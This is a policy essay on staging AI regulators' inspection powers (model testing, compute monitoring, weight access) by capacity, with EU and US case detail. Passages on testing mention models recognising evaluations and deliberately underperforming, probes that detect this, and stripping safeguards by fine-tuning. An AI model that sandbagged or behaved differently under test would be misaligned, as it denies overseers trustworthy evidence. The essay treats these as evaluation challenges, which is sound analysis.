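# Conditioning AI regulators' powers on demonstrated technical and institutional capacity

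## The proposal and the terms it uses

Several governments now have, or want, legal powers to inspect the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These powers let an agency test a model before its public release, find out who is using the largest computing clusters, or examine the model itself. A legislature can grant them all at once, or in stages that each take effect only when the agency has shown that it is competent and secure enough to use the powers that stage adds. Such a requirement is a capacity condition.

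The proposal responds to the fact that an agency can receive a power in a single day but needs years to build the ability to use it. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, write that it takes time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and information-sharing, and design authorities that are flexible and still lawful. If governments start this work only when the risks have become unmistakable, they argue, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a similar case for settling who will act, and with what authority and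 expertise, well before a model crosses a dangerous threshold. These arguments leave open whether the power should arrive before the capacity, alongside it or after it.

### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". Last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today.

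A law needs a threshold that stays fixed long enough for companies to know whether it applies to them. Many legislators have based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise it by rule (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The EU presumes that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025).

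Thresholds on inputs are easy to check, but they become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It uses a capability threshold instead: the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. An agency can read a compute figure from a company's records, but to apply a capability threshold it must be able to measure capability. So even who is subject to a power can depend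 on the agency's competence.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model without its developer, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Winter and Bullock observe that a company can hold a model back if it discovers a dangerous ability before release, but that the delay achieves little if a foreign government already has the weights.

### Three intrusive powers

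An intrusive power is a legal power to see or enter what a company would otherwise keep private.

Weight access is the power to examine a model's weights, either on the developer's premises or by holding a copy. For example, an inspector might retrain a copy of the model at the developer's office to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed.

Compute monitoring is the power to learn who is using large amounts of AI computing hardware, where, and for what. An agency exercises it when it makes companies report their large data centres and the large cloud computing jobs they run for foreign customers, two of the requirements in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Caputo explains that training a frontier model by sheer scale takes scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a regulator who tracks those can see who is scaling up and roughly how capable their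 models will be. He also warns that the method becomes less effective as companies find other sources of capability, such as letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it.

Pre-deployment testing is testing of a model by or for the government before its release. In the form set out in Executive Order 14409, developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order makes this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, so strictly speaking it is not yet a power. The Center for American Progress regards it as voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models within two weeks of the order.

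All three are powers to find things out. Lawmakers can choose whether to add the power to stop a release or fine a company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has both kinds of power. In the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026, the government's evaluator could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's proposal eight days later would let the government block or reverse one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the two proposals. Whether a regulator can block a release affects how much capacity is enough, because a mistaken finding does some damage in a confidential report but much more when it takes a product off the market.

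### Technical and institutional capacity

Technical capacity is the staff, tools and methods an agency needs to reach correct findings about AI systems. Institutional capacity is the budget, leadership, independence, procedures and security it needs to act on those findings reliably and lawfully. An agency can have technical capacity without institutional capacity, or the reverse.

Suppose an institute has forty researchers, half of them recruited from AI companies, and can show within a week of receiving a new model that the model would help a novice make a nerve agent. But its budget expires every March, its director can be dismissed at will by a minister who is courting the model's developer, and its test results are stored on ordinary laptops. This institute has technical capacity but very little institutional capacity, so its finding, though correct, may be suppressed or leaked.

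A long-established telecommunications regulator might have its own revenue, a board on fixed terms, vetted staff, secure rooms and an appeals procedure that the courts respect, but nobody who can tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it poorly. If that regulator took over AI testing, it would issue its orders carefully and lawfully, but they could well be wrong.

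A reviewer who tested whether the two agencies could find a hidden flaw in a model would judge the institute ready, but one who audited their security would choose the regulator. A capacity condition should therefore cover both technical and institutional capacity, probably with different tests.

Other papers divide technical and institutional capacity differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats institutions and organisation as one of six dimensions of a government's readiness, and technical safety and evaluation as another. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) counts expertise as part of institutional capacity, along with funding, independence, legal authority and the existence of a dedicated body. Separating technical from institutional capacity is more useful for deciding when to grant a power, because gaps in each have different remedies.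 A government can borrow an engineer from a national laboratory, but it usually has to legislate to make a director hard to dismiss.

Legal authority is separate from both technical and institutional capacity, because a body cannot gain it by hiring more researchers or moving to a safer building. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that legislators and ministers had set up almost every evaluation body there without power to act on its findings.

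### Four ways to grant a power

A legislature can grant a power at once, so that it takes effect together with the law, whatever state the agency is in.

A law can set a fixed date for a regulator's powers to begin. The EU did this in its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes how the Act applies in phases. The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A fixed date gives an agency time to prepare, but its powers begin whether or not it has used that time. Changing the date requires an amendment, such as the one the EU passed in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk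 systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

It can delay the power until there is a readiness finding, a formal decision that the agency has met a capacity condition. For instance, the agency might get access to model weights when an outside panel certifies that its secure facility has withstood a simulated break-in.

Or it can set a default date on which the power takes effect unless someone shows that the agency is not ready. In the same example, weight access would begin on 1 January 2029 unless the panel had by then found the facility inadequate, in which case it would be delayed by six months.

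| Way of granting the power | What starts it | What happens if nobody acts | Who has to prove something |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The law takes effect | The power begins | Nobody |
| Fixed date | The date arrives | The power begins | Nobody |
| Readiness finding | Someone decides that the agency is ready | The power never begins | Those who think the agency ready |
| Default date | The date arrives without a finding of unreadiness | The power begins | Those who think the agency unready |

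Only the readiness finding fully enforces a capacity condition. A default date still tests capacity but reverses the burden of proof, which changes who gains from delay. A company that wants to avoid inspection can benefit from a readiness review that takes years or that nobody funds. With a default date, the company would have to present evidence that the agency is unfit.

A capacity condition resembles the if-then rules that Winter and Bullock recommend, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. AI developers have made commitments of this form about their own models, promising to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. In a capacity condition, the trigger is the agency's ability.

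A law can also contain such a condition implicitly. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to have their models tested before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, but would let them go ahead if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. Khan comments that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed CAISI would have the legal power from the first day but would be unable to use it whenever two companies released models in the same month.

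### What can begin while a power waits

A capacity condition limits only the agency's use of intrusive powers, so companies' duties can start whether or not the agency has met it. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models came under their obligations on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections or fine them, as Gao Ya (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. California's SB 53 rests on a similar idea. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it while public bodies check the claims in parallel. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) went further, arguing that because it was unclear whether governments could quickly learn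 to evaluate models reliably, developers should have to prove that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits.

The capacity an agency needs to administer a disclosure duty depends on whether companies publish the information or report it in confidence. If a company must publish its safety policy, the agency needs little more than a website and staff to check for missing policies. If the company must report sensitive test results in confidence, the agency must be able to keep them secret, and Winter and Bullock doubt that American state governments can protect the more detailed material. Some modest test of the agency's security may therefore belong even in a law that grants no right of entry.

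Disclosure does not replace inspection either. Khan observes that under OpenAI's transparency provisions, the developer would write the safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, but this would not establish whether the report was complete.

### The case on each side

The argument for waiting is that an unready agency can do harm with its powers. It may leak the model weights it asked to see, and so cause the theft that the regime exists to prevent. It may clear a dangerous model or condemn a harmless one. It may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it regulates. An agency that cannot assess a model itself will rely on the developer's assessment, and Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.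 Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government with new regulatory powers will look for reasons to use them. A test of competence does little to prevent such deliberate abuse, because a skilled agency can also misuse its powers. Only the parts of institutional capacity that concern independence and lawful procedure address this risk.

The argument against waiting is that an agency without powers may never become ready. People learn to examine models by examining them, and good researchers have little reason to join an office that lacks access. Winter and Bullock want governments to begin gathering information now, partly because agencies learn to handle sensitive material through practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that respond too early may entrench bad policy, while those that delay may leave the public exposed. A capacity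 condition adds the risk that a threat could arrive while the only agency with a mandate to investigate is still trying to qualify for its powers.

### Where the evidence lies

No government has run a staged system like this for AI long enough to judge it by its results, so the evidence has to come from older fields where officials gained access to private or dangerous things and had to learn to use that access well.

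Bank supervision is the closest match for technical capacity. Supervisors read banks' confidential books and assess mathematical models built by bank staff, who are usually better paid than the supervisors. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes the Basel II rules, an international standard for bank capital, as a case in which regulators had formal authority over banks' risk models but lacked the skill to assess them. An AI agency reviewing a developer's safety tests is in a similar position, though AI systems, unlike bank risk models, gain new abilities every few months.

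Nuclear inspection is relevant to how AI regulators might handle access and secrecy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter sites that states would prefer to keep closed, under agreements that have expanded over time. Proposals for an international AI inspectorate often use the IAEA as their model. However, inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, and they can't do the same with a trained AI model, because its files can be copied in minutes.

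Pandemic surveillance is the loosest of the three comparisons because it has no regulated company at its centre, but it is useful for studying how to measure readiness. Experts scored countries on their preparedness before 2020, and those scores can be checked against what happened in the pandemic that followed. An assessor certifying an AI agency would also have to measure readiness, but so far there has been no comparable event to check the certificate against.

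## What each power requires of the agency that holds it

An agency that tests a model before release sees how one product behaves. Compute monitoring exposes more, because the agency learns what many companies are doing with their hardware, most of them under no suspicion. Access to a model's weights exposes the model itself, the asset a frontier developer guards most closely. Compute monitoring requires an organisation with little in common with a testing laboratory, so the demands on the agency do not simply grow with how much each power exposes.

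### Pre-deployment testing

Most investigative powers let an agency obtain evidence that already exists. The AI Now Institute, a research group, notes that American agencies can subpoena existing documents or oral testimony. Testing a model creates new evidence, and the agency has to answer for its quality.

The agency usually receives an account on an interface, through which its staff send text and files and get the model's replies. The weights stay on the developer's servers. With this access, staff can test the product as the public will use it, but they can't find out what information the model contains. If they ask how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses, they have learned that a safeguard worked once. The model may still contain the information, and someone may eventually find a wording that gets round the refusal.

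Testers also ask for a version of the model with its safeguards removed. They use it to measure what a malicious user could do after bypassing the safeguards, and test the ordinary version to see how hard that bypass is. An agency needs both results and has to report them separately. It also has to secure the account it uses to reach the version without safeguards, since anyone who steals the password gets a frontier model that never refuses requests.

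The staff must then choose the tests. To measure hacking ability, they might have the model try to break into a mock company network. To measure help with biological weapons, they might have novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, half using the model and half using an ordinary search engine. If test questions are public, the answers may have been in the model's training data, which would make its score too high. Success on a mock network without defenders is weak evidence that the model could break into a company whose staff watch for alarms all night. The agency also needs a chemist to write hard chemistry questions and mark the answers.

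Even a well-chosen test gives too low a score if the testers use the model poorly. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. A model that fails a task when asked once in a plain sentence may succeed when it can write and run code, reason for longer or try again. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in on 2% of attempts. A tester who allows five attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.98⁵), and will probably report that the model cannot do it. A criminal who allows a hundred has an 87% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

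More attempts help, but only slowly. If a model fails *n* times out of *n*, the highest success rate that still fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. After a hundred failures the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another hundred attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. So an unbroken run of failures cannot rule out success for an attacker who is willing to try as often as the tester did. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked, which is reasonable for a break-in and much less so for a recipe that only a chemist could check.)

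Interpreting the results takes longer than running the tests. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that a tool in the test environment crashed, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. A success may mean that the model found the answer file. Somebody has to read the records to find out. Suppose an agency sets 200 tasks and allows 20 attempts at each, with every attempt taking two hours. If 100 attempts run at a time, the computers finish all 4,000 in 80 hours. If a person needs 15 minutes to read each record, the reading takes 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for a team of ten. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, so the team would have little more than a week left to prepare the tests, repeat the doubtful ones and write the report.

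A deadline like that also puts pressure on judgement. The AI Now Institute describes how the US Food and Drug Administration negotiates fees with the drug industry and reports back to the companies on whether it met its deadlines. By one 2022 estimate, those fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. The institute thinks this arrangement gives the industry leverage. An AI agency facing a release date would have a similar reason to finish on time, even when it should recheck an odd result.

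A test result applies to one version of one model, and it dates quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that developers were already changing their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes to add a feature and sometimes to fix a fault. An agency that tests models therefore needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to justify another test, and enough staff to apply that rule all year. Ball concludes that regulators should oversee companies and their practices instead of individual models. That would make frequent changes less of a problem, but the agency would then need people who can audit a company as well as people who can test a model.

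### Compute monitoring

A frontier training run is hard to hide because of its size. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for a hundred days. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the largest run possible by 2030 would draw five gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce.

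The agency starts with a register of computing clusters. Every operator above a certain size reports where its cluster is, who owns it, and how many chips of each type it contains. Staff check the entries against chipmakers' sales records, electricity contracts and satellite images, mainly to find unreported clusters, which takes more work than correcting existing entries.

A register of owners does not show who is using the chips, because many AI companies rent them. A cloud provider has to identify its customer and then the customer's parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 16 November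 2026 the bureau issued a rule that narrows this exemption. An exporter of advanced chips will need a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to certain foreign customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, counts for about 15,800 of those units, so the limit equals about 760 chips. A customer with that many would need ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule thus obliges BIS to look at customers far smaller than a frontier developer. The limit is this low because a developer could split its rentals among front companies. If it rented 700 chips through each of forty companies, it would stay under the limit every time and have 28,000 in total. Training across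 separate sites is slower but possible. To catch such a scheme, the bureau needs fraud investigation skills that even an excellent model tester may lack, such as reading foreign company registers, recognising shell companies and proving what an exporter knew.

### Checking where the chips are

Customer checks fail if the chips are not at the location recorded in the paperwork. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check the location of advanced chips abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility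 inspections, attestations by the company and location signals from the chip as ways to do this.

An attestation is a signed statement, and it is worth as much as the agency's ability to catch a false one.

An inspector who picks chips at random can detect missing ones with surprisingly few checks. If 5% of the chips in a data centre are missing, looking for 59 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gone (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). If 1% are missing, the same chance requires about 300 checks. But the calculation no longer holds if the operator knows the inspection date and can borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, though Rehman is a blogger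 who disclaims any legal expertise.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds comes from a chip at most 200 kilometres away along the cable. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and lets another machine answer in its place. It also raises false alarms, because network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is. The agency would need trusted servers in many countries and engineers who understand both the network and the chip.

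Industry sources disagree about whether this can work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Its later actions also suggest that it can. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that the company announced wider export-control programmes at the end of November. According to Faisal, Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track processors for government audits.

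The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and by July 2026 it was in line to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's endorsement as the last approval the measure needed to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

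The March text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. An understaffed department would have a strong incentive to choose attestations, which require the least work from it. Its capacity would then determine how strict the law was in practice.

### Matching reports to training runs

An agency that knows where the chips are and who rents them still does not know what they computed. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive regular usage reports from the largest data centres, without customers' names, and check them by sending challenges to randomly chosen chips. Each challenge is a small puzzle that an idle chip can solve in time. If no answer arrives, the chip may be busy with a training run that nobody reported. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors could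 later visit to check the chips against the reports.

But chips are busy for many reasons. Suppose a data centre with 30,000 chips runs at full load for three months, and no developer has notified the agency of a training run there. The cause could be undeclared training of a frontier model, a popular chatbot answering its users, or several thousand small jobs for pharmaceutical companies. An engineer with detailed records of power use and network traffic could often tell which, because training tends to make thousands of chips work in step and exchange results at regular intervals. Monthly totals would not show that pattern. If the agency guesses wrong, it either misses the run it was set up to find or demands explanations from a company that has done nothing wrong.

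The finding can also be correct but irrelevant, because compute thresholds go out of date. Ball expected the cost of any given capability to fall by a factor of ten within about a year. On that trend, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need 2,900 next year, and the building that houses them would be much less noticeable. The agency needs someone who follows the research closely enough to tell when the reporting threshold no longer covers the models that matter.

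### The capacity of the Bureau of Industry and Security

In the United States, much of this work would fall to BIS, which is already struggling with its workload. Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that its enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*). He was asking for money, so he had reason to overstate the problem, but the numbers support him. The bureau's total 2026 budget figure comes from Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the enforcement figures come from Kessler.

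| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Twenty-five people abroad have to follow up suspicions about every kind of controlled export, including chips. The November rule on remote access, which came four months after Kessler's testimony, added to their work.

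Congress may provide most of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* sets aside $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security. A year earlier, the bureau got about $68 million less than the $303 million it requested in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

Staff are harder to get than money. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2025 that the bureau's funded positions had grown by 182 in eleven years, from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. The 2027 budget request would add 370 positions to the enforcement unit alone in one year. Funding a position only allows the bureau to hire someone, and new agents need time before they can run a case across several countries. GAO also recommended that the Commerce Department plan its workforce over the long term, and the department agreed.

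The kind of staff an agency has matters too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists the positions in the request as 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 specialised engineers, who would decide licence questions and testify at criminal trials. This is a sensible way to staff a bureau that catches smugglers, but it adds few people who could distinguish a training run from a chatbot serving many users. The bureau's remit is exports, so keeping a register of clusters inside the United States would be an additional task.

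Kessler also points to penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This is weak evidence of monitoring capacity, because the annual total depends on a few large cases and hardly at all on how many diverted chips the bureau misses. One recent settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million.

### What the weights show

Belfield expects independent testing to require access to the model through an interface and "perhaps the weights themselves". The argument for access beyond an interface is that an inspector can do a few things only with the weights or with a developer's close cooperation.

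In a fine-tuning test, an inspector continues the model's training on a small set of examples and measures what changes. Ball notes that people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. A fine-tuning test measures how much effort this takes. If two hundred examples and an afternoon of training are enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, its safeguards work against ordinary customers but not against someone who steals the weights.

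Fine-tuning can also reveal an ability that a model failed to show in ordinary tests, either because the testers prompted it poorly or because it held back. The difficulty is telling whether the inspector uncovered the ability or taught it. A model that writes working attack code after fifty examples almost certainly had the skill beforehand, while one that needs half a million probably learned it from them. Competent people will disagree about cases in between, and an agency should expect developers to dispute its findings in those cases.

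An inspector with access to the model's weights can also examine its internal activity, the numbers the model computes while it works on a reply. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict something about the situation, such as whether the model is treating the conversation as a test. If the probe indicates that it was doing so during the agency's own evaluations, good behaviour in those evaluations is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. But if every test in the inspector's examples was multiple-choice and every real conversation was ordinary prose, the probe may have learned only to recognise multiple-choice questions. A careful inspector therefore tries the probe on new material in other formats, then alters the activity it reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Few people can do this work well, and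 finding nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong place.

A simpler use of the weights is to confirm which model the agency has tested. Staff who test a model through an interface cannot tell which model is answering. If they have the weight files, they can compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. Developers update their models so often that the two will frequently differ. A mismatch shows that something changed, but the staff have to test again to learn whether the change matters.

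### On the developer's premises or by holding a copy

An inspector can do all of this work at the developer's office, on the developer's machines. The weights stay where they were, so the inspection creates no new place to steal them from. The agency still needs vetted staff and strict rules on what they carry in and out, but it doesn't need its own computing cluster.

An agency that tests a model on the developer's machines depends on the developer. The developer's engineers set up the machines and may be able to see which tests the inspectors run. A developer that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to. Some tests are secret because a good set of questions about nuclear or biological weapons reveals what matters in building one, and an agency may be unwilling to load those questions onto a company's computers. Inspectors are also limited to the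 hours and computing time the company grants. These problems can arise even when the developer acts in good faith, and an agency could reduce them by bringing its own sealed equipment.

An agency that holds a copy of the model avoids these limits. It can test in private, repeat an experiment a year later, and compare a suspicious new model with its predecessor. But it has to run the model itself. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Just loading it requires about fifteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, and full retraining by the usual methods needs about eight times as much memory. The agency also has to guard the copy against theft, because two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a fast office connection in under half an hour.

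The agency's copy also gives thieves a second target. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5% chance of stealing them from the agency. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, more than three times the risk without the agency's copy. An agency with better security than the developer's would add less risk, but it would always add some. If an agency keeps copies from five developers in one building, a single intruder could steal all five. The agency also cannot undo a mistake by deleting its copy, because it cannot prove that nobody made another.

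A copy of a model held by the agency also goes out of date. If the developer updates the model every week, the agency must either study an old version or arrange frequent transfers, each of which somebody could intercept. For most questions about a model about to go on sale, examining it on the developer's premises gives the agency nearly the same evidence at much less risk. The agency has the strongest case for holding a copy when its tests are secret or it has reason to distrust the developer.

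### Comparing the requirements

Because these two forms of weight access make such different demands, each has its own row here.

| Power | Specialist skills | Equipment | Security needed | Harm if done badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Elicitation, statistics, experts in hacking, biology and chemistry | Mock networks, unpublished questions, computers to run the tests | Protection for test results, questions and the account that never refuses | The agency clears a dangerous model or delays a harmless one |
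| Compute monitoring | Fraud and export investigators, data-centre and network engineers | Chip register, sales and power records, servers for location checks | Protection for the business secrets of many companies | The agency misses a hidden training run or accuses an innocent customer |
| Weight access on the developer's premises | Fine-tuning, analysis of internal activity | Mostly the developer's, plus the agency's own software | Vetted inspectors, control of what they carry in and out | The agency gives false reassurance or leaks a developer's methods |
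| Weight access by holding a copy | The same, plus staff to run and guard a secure cluster | An isolated cluster able to run and retrain the model | Defences that can withstand a foreign intelligence service | Thieves obtain the model, and nobody can recall it |

If a legislature reduced these requirements to a single capacity score with a pass mark, it could grant an agency powers it can't use safely or withhold powers it could use well. For example, a testing institute might score 9 out of 10 for model science, 3 for investigation and 3 for security, while an export-control bureau scores 2, 7 and 6. Both average 5. A pass mark of 5 would let the institute hold copies of frontier models despite its security score of 3. A pass mark of 6 would stop it from testing models through an interface, which it could already do well.

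A single capacity score fails even if each power has its own pass mark. Let *S* be the score, *t* the pass mark for testing, and *m* the pass mark for compute monitoring. The institute is fit to test models and the bureau is not, so *S*(institute) ≥ *t* > *S*(bureau). The bureau is fit to monitor compute and the institute is not, so *S*(bureau) ≥ *m* > *S*(institute). The institute would have to score both higher and lower than the bureau, which is impossible whatever the weights and pass marks. A law that makes these powers conditional on capacity therefore needs a separate condition for each power, with a minimum for every skill and safeguard that power depends on. An average would not be enough, because strength in one area cannot always make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent scientists do not protect an agency's copy of a model from theft.

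## Powers and capacity at AI agencies in 2026

Real agencies' powers and capacity are nearly as mismatched as those of the hypothetical testing institute and export bureau in that example. The European Commission's AI Office has wide legal powers but only a few dozen people to use them on frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is good at testing models but cannot require anyone to hand one over. The American testing centre cannot require this either, and in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its results.

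### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the Commission. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Office's powers start with paperwork and can end with taking a model off the market.

Under Article 91, the office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, summaries of its training data and similar records. Much of what the office knows about a model will come from these records, so it needs staff who can tell when something is missing.

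Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, alerts it to a systemic risk. The office can appoint panel members to do the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Source code, the program that trains or runs a model, does not contain the weights. The office would therefore have to request the weights under the provision for other technical means, and a company could argue in court that this provision does not cover them.

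If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the company to comply, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before evaluating a model or demanding such measures, the office can hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed.

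Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. He gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for a company that ignores an information request or denies access to a model. That seems to be a mistake, because Article 101 lists both failures among those that carry the 3% maximum. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) also gives 3% as the ceiling for misleading answers. If the maximum fine for refusing an evaluation were a third of the maximum for failing it, a company that expected a bad result would have more reason to refuse.

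The office has held all of these powers since 2 August 2026, and the stages in the sequence depend on what the company does. The office does not have to show that it can run a sound evaluation before it starts one. These articles do not require a company to submit a model for testing before release, so the office evaluates a model only if it decides to.

### The staff in Brussels

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* also put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had given the European Parliament a slightly higher number earlier in the year. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, replying to a Polish member, said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

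Both figures almost certainly describe the same unit. People may have left between the two counts, or Virkkunen may have included some temporary staff. The small gap matters less than the staff's expertise. Only a majority of the 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so probably far fewer could judge a model's advice on growing a virus.

Commission guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control of a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. Dividing 36 people evenly would assign nine to each risk. All nine would need nearly three weeks to read the records of the 200-task test described earlier, and those records cover only one version of one model.

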